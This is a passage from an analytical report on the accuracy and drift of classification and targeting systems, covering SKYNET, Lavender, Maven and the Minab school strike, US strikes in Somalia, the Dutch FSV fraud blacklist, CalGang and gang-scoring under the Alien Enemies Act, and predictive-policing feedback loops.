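| False positive rate | Innocent users flagged | Couriers flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
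|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | 278 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | 6,250 | 10% |

These classifiers are much stronger than the tools described so far, such as the court tools Pollanen studied, which had likelihood ratios between 2 and 6. Even so, nine in ten of the better version's flags would be wrong.

The rates are unreliable because seven people are too few to measure sensitivity well, and 0.008 percent of a sample of 100,000 is only eight people. The NSA may have looked only at the highest scores, which should be more reliable than the average flag. But the user with the highest score in the slides was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the slides labelled a member of al-Qaeda. He denied it. A reporter who covers militants visits the same places as their couriers and talks to some of the same people.

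The slides describe SKYNET as a way of finding leads, and no public document links a SKYNET score to a drone strike. They do not support the suggestion in some later articles that SKYNET had led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that the United States kills people based on metadata (records of who called whom, when and where), which makes a link possible but doesn't establish one.

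### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 people and that the number changed with the threshold for marking someone.

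Lavender reportedly learned from data on known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Abraham also drew on a book in which the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit lists features that such a system could use, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. War makes such features less informative, because many civilians also lose their phones and flee their homes.

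One source objected that the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A classifier trained on that data will tend to flag other people who live and communicate like civil servants. It will also appear accurate if the people who check it use the same loose definition of a militant.

The 10 percent error rate came from a check early in the war. According to the officers, staff examined a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list. The 10 percent figure is a false discovery rate, and it implies that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked had no such affiliation. The officers said the mistakes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and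 people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

The law also requires more than affiliation. An army may attack fighters and civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, but a clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is normally neither. If the 90 percent included such clerks, the army could lawfully attack a smaller share of the people marked.

### What 90 percent precision would require

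Gaza had about 2.3 million people before the war, roughly half of them children. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 fighters, and Islamic Jihad had several thousand more. This suggests that somewhere around 2 to 3 percent of adults were militants. By the formula given earlier, 90 percent precision would then require these likelihood ratios:

- at a base rate of 2 percent, (90 ÷ 10) × (98 ÷ 2) = 441
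- at a base rate of 3 percent, (90 ÷ 10) × (97 ÷ 3) = 291

SKYNET's slides reported a ratio of 278 for its weaker version, so a figure this large is conceivable for an agency that can monitor nearly everyone's phone. Israeli intelligence had also watched Gaza closely for years.

The number of people marked is harder to reconcile with 90 percent accuracy. If 90 percent of the 37,000 flags were correct, Lavender identified 33,300 militants. If 2 percent of Gaza's roughly 1.2 million adults were militants, there would be only 24,000 to find, so at most 65 percent of the flags could be correct. If 3 percent were militants, there would be 36,000. To reach 90 percent accuracy, Lavender would then have had to flag more than nine in ten of them while wrongly flagging only about one in 300 other adults.

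It seems more likely that "affiliated with Hamas" covered many people who were not fighters than that Lavender was that good. A broader category would fit the complaint about the training data. It would also have a higher base rate, so a system could reach 90 percent precision on it with weaker evidence.

### Twenty seconds of review

The officers said that before authorising a strike on a person Lavender had marked, they often spent about 20 seconds checking that the target was a man. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a female target meant a mistake. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

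A check of this kind can remove some errors. If every real militant was a man and half of the wrongly marked people were women, the check would have a likelihood ratio of 2 and raise precision from 90 to about 95 percent, but it would change almost nothing if the wrongly marked people were mostly policemen and militants' brothers. Of the mistakes the officers described, the check could detect only some of those involving relatives or phones that had changed hands.

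Misidentified targets may also have been a minority of the civilians killed. According to two of the officers, in the first weeks of the war the army permitted strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and it often bombed the targets at home. If 100 such strikes each killed 15 bystanders and one target in ten was misidentified, the dead would include ten misidentified targets and 1,500 bystanders. A more precise classifier would not have saved most of the bystanders, because the army had decided in advance to accept their deaths.

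The Israeli military denied that it uses an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition. It also denied having a policy of killing large numbers of people in their homes.

The dispute is partly about terminology, since a database that ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants is a classifier in this report's sense, whatever the army calls it. Abraham's account also has some outside support from a recorded talk that the Guardian reported on in 2024. In it, an officer from the same intelligence unit described using machine learning to find Hamas commanders in 2021, and said that people, not the software, made the decisions. It is much harder to establish how officers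 used the list in late 2023. The six officers' accounts agree on the main points, but nobody has published the list, the validation sample or the record of any single review.

### What Maven does

Maven, the US military's main targeting system, consists of two kinds of software that news reports often confuse. The first is computer vision, which detects people, vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that Google helped develop it but left in 2018 after protests, and that the software company Palantir took over. The accuracy figure of about 60 percent given earlier is for this kind of image recognition.

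The second is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which staff use to plan strikes. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen, suggests and ranks targets, and works out details such as fuel and munitions. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that this reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for the system.

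Computer vision can identify an object correctly and still contribute to a wrongful death. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed the driver and one passenger. A second passenger, a farm worker named Barakat, lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that the three friends were driving home from work at an olive press.

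The software correctly detected the vehicle, but it had no means of determining from the air whether the men inside were fighters. Shabibi reports that the military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

The school that US missiles hit on 28 February 2026 stood within the outer walls of a Revolutionary Guard base. AP found that it had once been part of the base and that some of its pupils were officers' children. But by 2016, satellite images showed a separate entrance and a fence between the school and the rest of the base, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, citing CNN. The school also had its own website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

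US planners worked from a target database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the database. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry, according to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times investigation. The Defense Intelligence Agency has been building a replacement, MARS, for years, but the project remains far behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office's *Defense Intelligence* sets out the project's technical and operational risks.

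Press accounts differ on how the building was listed in the database. Most describe it as part of a naval base. According to the news digest Newser, the Washington Post's sources said the military had categorised it as a factory and might have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Both could be true, since a base can contain a factory, but the database entry is not public.

The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and mosques. These lists can catch mistakes in a target list, but one missing piece of information could cause errors in both. AP reports that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school, so it was presumably missing from the no-strike list.

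After Pete Hegseth became defence secretary in 2025, he sharply cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had created in late 2022. The cuts ended its work updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that staff already knew the lists were out of date. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts. The cuts may have removed the last good chance to find the error, but they cannot explain why the analyst's note went unused between 2019 and 2025.

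### Warnings and pace

In July 2026 CNN reported that senior commanders had been warned that the intelligence behind their Iranian targets was years old. The targets "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted in Common Dreams. In a later CNN story, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they needed to supply targets quickly at the start of the war.

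If this is right, commanders had a reason to doubt the entry for the school, and doubt triggers the law's presumption of civilian status. But a warning that applies to a large part of a target list doesn't single out a school, and an officer who sees the same message on hundreds of entries may learn to ignore it, as doctors do with drug alerts.

The legal duty to verify a target applies even without a specific suspicion. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued within two weeks of the strike that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. American doctrine includes an optional process called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it also vetted them. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official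 said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

On that first day Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets, and US forces hit more than 3,000 in the opening days. The first day's average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't measure the time spent on each, because many people worked at once and planners had chosen fixed sites like the Minab base long before. The pace is therefore a poor excuse for not rechecking those sites. If a fresh check took two hours per site, 50 analysts could have rechecked 1,000 sites in a 40-hour week. The United States had time to do this before the war, because it had held the list for years and helped choose the day the war began.

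If the Minab site were the only wrong one among 1,000, the target list would have a precision of 99.9 percent. This is a best case, because nobody has published the number of other mistakes, but it shows why the Minab strike cannot prove that the list was inaccurate on average. A very accurate list can still contain a school, and the more sites an army hits from it in a day, the more likely it is to hit the school before anybody corrects the entry.

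### Human error and reliance on software

Less than three weeks after the strike, former officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. He noted that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site that planners already knew about.

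In September Bloomberg published a longer investigation, based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. That headline goes further than the findings, in which AI is one of four causes. The military reportedly relied on its targeting software for work that used to take human analysts hours.

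Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. EconoTimes reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision.

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. People created the wrong database entry and did not correct it. Software that draws on a database will repeat its errors, so Maven could have been working as designed when it recommended the school, as Bloomberg reported it did. A person could have approved the strike believing that somebody, or some system, had already checked the site. Petraeus's point is therefore compatible with over-reliance on AI, which is a failure by the people who use it.

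Albergotti's description of the normal review suggests how the gap could have arisen. In the last day or two before a strike, human reviewers look over the targets and, if they notice something odd, can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. But the comparison is most useful when a reviewer doesn't know that a building has changed, and that reviewer has no reason to ask for it. Running the comparison on every old entry would have avoided this problem. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone requested one for Minab.

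The claim that AI would have caught the error is plausible but untested. Maven, the US military's most advanced targeting software, was in use that day and did not prevent the strike. But nobody seems to have given it the task of looking for schools, so the strike is not evidence against a tool built to do that. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, warned of users "short-circuiting critical human review". He also told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

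### The death toll and the unreleased inquiry

Iran shut down the internet on the day of the strike and kept most foreign journalists out, so early death tolls came mainly from its government. Later counts are lower.

| Source | Number killed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian state media, other reports | 168 | Total, including adults |
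| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, 2 others and a fetus |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 children, all aged 13 or under |
| UN mission, October | 157 | |

Airwars (2026) has the most reliable count because it identified all 157 victims by name, partly by reconstructing family trees. AP gives Airwars's upper estimate as 168. That figure became a political symbol in Iran, and the national football team wore it on pins at the World Cup, although an Iranian prosecutor had already lowered it to 156 after DNA tests. Early counts, such as the 165 given at the start of this report, were probably somewhat too high.

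The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes, which is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. A purely accidental attack on a school is not normally a war crime, so a court would have to examine what commanders knew and whether they ignored it. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to make such an attack a war crime. The reported warnings are therefore more relevant to this question than the age of the database.

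The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Airwars notes that as of June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. President Trump said in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that anyone could ever say what happened.

A general from outside Central Command investigated and submitted a first version of his report in April. Cohen's sources said that Central Command then restricted access to the interviews, even though they could have helped commanders who were still bombing Iran avoid similar mistakes. The Pentagon also had not ordered the usual third stage of a damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the images and other intelligence about a strike. A US official gave a different explanation, saying that the independent inquiry replaced that stage and took longer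 because the failures went back years.

In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the Minab school report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises that story. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to admit that a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 had killed ten civilians and to explain how.

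Most of the changes announced since the strike add software. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon unveiled a programme for AI agents after the Los Angeles Times report. When asked about the flaws in MIDB, the Defense Intelligence Agency said only in general terms that its analysts are thorough. It has not said publicly that it has connected the separate tools or rechecked its old entries.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

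Researchers need to compare many strikes with and without AI targeting to tell whether it makes civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published the closest available comparison, which covers alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017.

The date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The strike and casualty counts are from Airwars' records, as given in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes the Intercept article. The last row of the table is calculated from those counts.

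| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mainly because the number of strikes rose from 64 to 153. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, but that increase is uncertain. If about 9 of the earlier strikes and 31 of the later ones harmed civilians, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the share of strikes harming civilians about a quarter of the time.

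Any of several other changes could explain the increase in civilian deaths, even without AI. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that strikes became far more frequent after President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in March 2017. Before the designation, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command also gained the power to approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

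The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period in the comparison includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. Comparing only those nine months with the months after Maven's arrival would better separate the effects of the two changes, though it would leave few strikes to analyse. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not would be most useful, but the Pentagon keeps the necessary information classified.

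The study therefore cannot show, and does not claim, that Maven caused more civilian deaths. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) makes the narrower claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that claim, but they would also fit a small improvement in accuracy that looser rules had hidden.

Manson's account of the early software makes a large improvement unlikely. Bot Mutiny reports that the first models correctly detected objects less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.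 Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk, but the people living under the drones were in as much danger as people elsewhere.

### The case that targeting software protects civilians

Software can also look for protected sites on a target list. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking every target against public sources such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person, according to The Decoder. A correct flag may prevent a strike on a school. A false flag takes up some of an analyst's time, whereas in this report's other examples it harms an innocent person.

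Suppose a list has 3,000 targets, of which 30 are actually civilian sites. If the software flags 80 percent of those 30 and 5 percent of the rest, it finds 24 civilian sites and raises about 149 false alarms. Only about 14 percent of its flags are correct. That would be a scandal in a benefits agency, but here it means that analysts examine 173 sites and, if they recognise the civilian ones, remove 24 from the list. The software also draws on a separate source, as HMRC's payroll check does. The Minab school was about as easy a case as such software could get, because it had a website and a business listing.

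A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes civilian protection as a new focus for the company. Albergotti compares the debate with the one about self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but, in his view, far fewer deaths overall than human drivers.

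The comparison with cars is useful mainly for the differences it shows. Outsiders can count cars' crashes and the miles they drive, and a safer car doesn't cause people to drive many times as far. Targeting software is meant to let armies strike more targets, faster. If it halved the number of civilians killed per strike while the number of strikes rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, as in Somalia, about 20 percent more civilians would die. More strikes might save lives by ending a war sooner, but whether they would is a question about strategy that can't be answered by measuring the software's accuracy.

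Armies also do not publish the figures needed to count errors. Even when the US military reported civilian deaths in Somalia, it confirmed only 5, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimated between 91 and 167. Local reports can be wrong, and US officials may have intelligence that Airwars lacks, but with a gap this wide, no one can tell whether a new tool has helped. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates in 2025. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command had acknowledged 106 airstrikes in Somalia in 2026 by 3 December.

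## How categories and records drift over time

The US military's entry for the Minab school was probably correct when an analyst first made it, and became wrong when the building became a school. *Category drift* is a change over time in what a category covers, how accurate its records are or what happens to its members, without a new decision that the harm is still justified. It takes four forms. The world can change while the record stays the same, as at Minab. Other offices can adopt a label and attach new harms to it. An institution can move the category's boundary because it wants more or fewer members. Finally, the people who judge cases can widen their idea of the category as true cases become rare.

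### Records that outlast the facts

A list gets less accurate every year that nobody checks it. If a share *s* of its true members leave the category each year, then

precision after t years = starting precision × (1 − s)ᵗ

Suppose 99 percent of the entries on a list of military sites are right, and 0.5 percent of the sites change use each year. After ten years, 94 percent would still be right. Gang membership changes much faster. *Gang Membership Between Ages 5 and 17 Years in the United States* (Pyrooz and Sweeten, 2015) estimated that about 36 percent of young gang members leave in a year. At that rate, only about 11 percent of the teenagers whom police correctly listed would still be members five years later. This calculation assumes nobody rejoins, and the members best known to the police may stay longer.

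Records in CalGang, California's shared police database of suspected gang members, are supposed to last five years. The period restarts whenever an agency adds new evidence, so the record of someone who lives among gang members and often meets the police may never expire. The California State Auditor's *The CalGang Criminal Intelligence System* (2016) found more than 600 people whose deletion dates were beyond the five-year limit, including more than 250 whose dates were over 100 years away.

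### The Dutch fraud blacklist

From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a database of possible and proven fraud, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It held 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people, according to *Belastingdienst Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

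Most entries concerned tax returns. Software rules had picked out many of these for unusual deductions, such as health or study costs. Staff uploaded these cases in bulk and ticked the "fraud" box by default. One employee explained that about 80 percent of these taxpayers had been unable to prove their deductions, but accepted that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraud. About 181,000 entries in that part of the database, or 47 percent, had the box ticked.

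Two departments also recorded almost every tip they received. An employee said staff disbelieved nine out of ten tips of the "my neighbour has a big car" kind but recorded them anyway. Another 45,735 entries were requests for information from other authorities, such as a council checking a welfare claim. About 1,500 entries concerned victims of fraud.

Those two departments generally did not record what their investigations found, so a suspicion stayed in FSV after staff had cleared the person. Staff could not erase entries, only hide them, which they did about 4,000 times in more than six years, mainly for duplicates and incomplete entries. On the day the tax authority switched FSV off, it deleted 52 percent of the entries because they were too old.

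FSV was originally meant for the department that dealt with small and medium-sized businesses. About 160 employees had access on the first day and more than 5,000 by May 2019, when a review found that some 3,700 of them did not need it. The new users attached new consequences to an entry. Officials could consult FSV when deciding whether to fine someone, and three models for checking VAT returns treated being listed as a sign of risk. Officials sometimes automatically refused people a payment plan or a debt settlement because they were in FSV. Some counter staff could see only whether a person was listed, so they could not tell an anonymous tip from a proven fraud.

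The software also showed anyone making a new entry how often the person already appeared. The tax authority explained in its privacy assessment that one tip counts for nothing, but two may justify an investigation. This works only if the entries are independent, but a neighbour who complained to both the council and the tax office could produce two entries, one for the tip and one for the council's request for information.

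People could not correct any of this, because the tax authority did not tell them they were listed. The regulator fined it €3.7 million in April 2022 for these and other breaches (EDPB, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, 2022). Of that, €750,000 was for inaccurate data and €250,000 was for keeping data too long, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The state has since begun paying compensation, and DutchNews.nl (2025) reported that nearly 12,000 of the recipients had been under scrutiny for too long.

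NL Times' *Over 25,000 fraud cases on the shelf at Dutch tax office* (2022) states that many people were on the FSV list only because of their ethnicity, a common claim that goes beyond the regulator's findings. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found a nationality in the notes of 0.3 percent of the tax entries and 1 percent of the benefit entries. Staff could have selected people by nationality without writing it down, so these figures don't rule out discrimination or establish its extent. The same article reports that closing the database left more than 25,000 fraud cases waiting, because the replacement system still had privacy problems.

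### From gang databases to deportation

CalGang held about 150,000 people in 2016, 85 percent of them Latino or African American, according to Ho's *Auditor calls for DOJ oversight of Calif. gang database*. The state auditor examined the records of 100 people at four police agencies. The agencies lacked adequate support for listing 13 of them, and for 131 of the 563 pieces of evidence in the 100 files. Those 13 may still have been gang members, but some entries in the database were plainly wrong. It showed 42 people as less than a year old when police entered them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". Sonoma County had listed a man for admitting membership when he was booked into jail, although its own files recorded that he had denied it.

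Police officials told the auditor that an entry had little effect on anyone, because CalGang only pointed officers to other files. Its rules forbade using it to screen job applicants or as the basis for expert opinion. But three agencies used it for employment or military screening, and the auditor found at least four appeal cases that cited it to support expert opinions on gang membership.

The consequences of gang membership became far more serious in March 2025, when President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, against members of Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. The proclamation covered members aged 14 or over who were Venezuelan citizens and were not US citizens or permanent residents. Earlier presidents had always used the Act against all the citizens of an enemy country, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal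 group that argues the law requires this. Deciding whether someone belongs to a gang takes more judgment than establishing their nationality, for which a passport is good evidence.

Officers made that judgment with a points form attached to the Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025). No trained model was involved. The form listed 20 kinds of evidence, including these:

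| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Admitting membership to an officer, even unwittingly | 10 |
| Police or intelligence reports that name the person as a member | 4 |
| Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia or dress known to indicate allegiance | 4 |
| Group photos with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

Eight points were enough to classify someone as a member. Six or seven could be enough if the officer first consulted a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers. A supervisor had to approve every finding of membership.

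A tattoo and an item of clothing added up to eight points, but the officer then had to consult the lawyers because both were symbols. A tattoo and a police report also added up to eight, with no consultation required. If the police had based their report on the tattoo, the same tattoo counted twice. The guidance did not name CalGang or any other police database, but "law enforcement reporting" is broad enough to include one.

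The form also had a weak expiry rule. At least one category of evidence had to involve conduct, or "information received", within the past five years, so an old report would seem to qualify if one agency had sent it to another the previous week. A high score could classify someone as an alien enemy, but under a footnote, a score of five points or fewer was not a finding that they weren't one, and officers could reopen the case.

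The form did not specify which tattoos counted. A 2023 note by Border Patrol's El Paso office listed trains and stars on the shoulders as possible signs of gang membership. It described Chicago Bulls clothing, clocks and roses as typical of Venezuelan culture and not definite signs. *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (Sarabia Roman, 2025), filed in court on behalf of Venezuelans challenging their removal, includes the note and a Miami Herald report on 238 men whom the government had accused of gang membership and flown to a prison in El Salvador. The White House press secretary said officials used "a litany of criteria" (Aspen Public Radio, 2025).

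The guidance denied people a hearing, an appeal or court review. The Supreme Court ruled in April 2025 that they must have notice and a chance to challenge their removal. It later temporarily blocked removals in a Texas case. In September, a Fifth Circuit panel ruled that the government could not use the Alien Enemies Act against the people in that case (Mealey's, *Split 5th Circuit Blocks Putative Class Removal Under Alien Enemies Act*, 2025). The full Fifth Circuit (2025) set that ruling aside to rehear the case. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) dismissed the appeal without deciding whether the President had used the Act lawfully. By then the government had removed all three Venezuelans named in the case under ordinary immigration law. The lower court may still let others take their place.

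In Washington, another appeals court agreed to reconsider whether a judge may pursue criminal contempt proceedings over the transfers to El Salvador, according to *D.C. Circuit Grants En Banc Rehearing In Deportation Class Case* (Mealey's, 2026). None of these rulings decided whether a score of eight reliably identifies a gang member.

### When true cases become rare

A category can also widen without anyone changing its definition. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed volunteers 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. Half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout for one group, but for the other group that share fell to 6 percent after the first 200 dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier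 called purple.

Neither warning people about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented the effect. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. The same widening occurred when volunteers judged whether 800 faces looked threatening, and when they acted as an ethics committee for 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, volunteers rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

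A fraud team that reacted this way would start to treat careless mistakes as fraud as real fraud declined. Its false positive rate would rise while the base rate fell, and both changes would make its accusations less reliable. The team might not notice, because it would still be labelling many cases as fraud.

This seems to contradict the experiments in which people searching images missed more targets when targets were rare. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) gives a likely explanation. As targets grew rare, people who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to call something a target, while people who received no feedback became more willing. Staff who review fraud flags or military targets seldom learn whether they were right, so their work is closer to the condition without feedback. This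 is an inference, because the experiments used coloured dots and simple shapes and did not test any real agency.

They did not test language models either. A model that judges each case in a fresh session has no memory of earlier cases, so it can't drift in this way, but a model that works through a queue in one long conversation might. The nearest evidence suggests drift in the opposite direction. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured whichever answer was most common among the examples in its prompt. After a long run of honest claims, a model with that bias would be less likely to flag a doubtful one. But GPT-3 is long out of date, and researchers had supplied the examples, so someone would need to repeat the dot experiment on current models to find out which way they drift.

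### Past enforcement as training data

Errors in old records can spread to new software. Officials used FSV in 2013 to initially fill the risk model for benefits, so unchecked tips could influence whom the model picked out. In July 2022, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2022) advised the government to keep wrong or discriminatory old information out of future fraud assessments.

Even accurate records can skew a model's predictions, because an agency finds offences only where it looks. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use based on a national survey. Drug use was spread across the city, while the recorded crimes clustered in a few poorer and mostly non-white areas. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts, on the police records. The algorithm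 would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac simulated police finding 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts for those areas rose further.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled predictive policing as an urn of coloured balls in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. The urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and blue for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Suppose the districts have equal crime rates, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones because police used to patrol A more. The expected share of red balls stays at 60 percent, so on average new data never correct the old imbalance.

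If the crime rates differ at all, the district with more crime eventually gets nearly all the patrols. On average, A's count grows in proportion to B's count raised to the power of λ_A/λ_B, the ratio of their crime rates. Suppose A has 20 percent more crime than B and the counts start equal. By the time B's count has grown 100-fold, A's has grown about 250-fold. A then gets 72 percent of the patrols, although it has only 55 percent of the crime.

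Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. When police find a crime, they add a ball only some of the time, with a probability equal to the other district's share of the balls in the urn. Discoveries in a heavily patrolled district then count for less, and patrols settle in proportion to the real crime rates. Using crimes that residents report weakens the runaway effect but does not remove it if the data also include crimes that police discover.

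The main reply was *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, police followed PredPol's forecasts on some days and human analysts' forecasts on others. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. Its software based forecasts on reported crimes such as burglary, not on drug arrests. The trial is good evidence that the software was no more biased than the analysts, but both could have been biased in the same way.

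Victims' reports also have gaps. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá and found that districts where victims seldom go to the police get fewer patrols than their crime rates justify. Avoiding arrest data therefore removes one source of distortion but leaves the distortion from uneven reporting by victims. Heavier policing also makes a person's record less informative, as Pollanen describes with the surveillance ceiling.

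### Drift and legitimate revision

Institutions sometimes have good reason to change a category. In 2023, Pentagon officials with the authority to revise the rule did so openly, adopting a presumption of civilian status and giving their reasons. FSV changed without any such decision. The regulator searched the responsible department's minutes and found one passage about FSV's purpose, which was to collect fraud signals and record them uniformly, and that purpose does not justify refusing someone a payment plan.

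The use of the Alien Enemies Act combined the two. The President changed the category openly, so that part was a revision, whether or not it was lawful. But the form also gave four points to reports that police might have written only to help colleagues find a file. Under the cost formula, an entry that is 60 percent likely to be right is good enough when a wrong entry is at most 1.5 times as bad as a missing one. If wrongly deporting someone is nine times as bad as failing to deport a gang member, the required probability is 90 percent. An office that uses an existing label for a harsher purpose therefore needs to check the evidence again.

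Institutions can also change who a classifier flags without changing the category's definition, as the Israeli army did when it changed Lavender's threshold. A lower threshold produces more targets, which an army may want for reasons unrelated to the number of militants. A log of threshold changes would at least record who made each change and why.

### How to detect drift

An expiry date removes an entry unless somebody confirms it with new evidence. The formula for stale records gives the longest time an entry can last before then. If a list starts at 99 percent precision and must stay above 90 percent, entries can last about 19 years when 0.5 percent of them go out of date each year. If 36 percent go out of date each year, as with young gang members, entries can last only about 11 weeks. The software also has to enforce the expiry date, which CalGang's software did not do.

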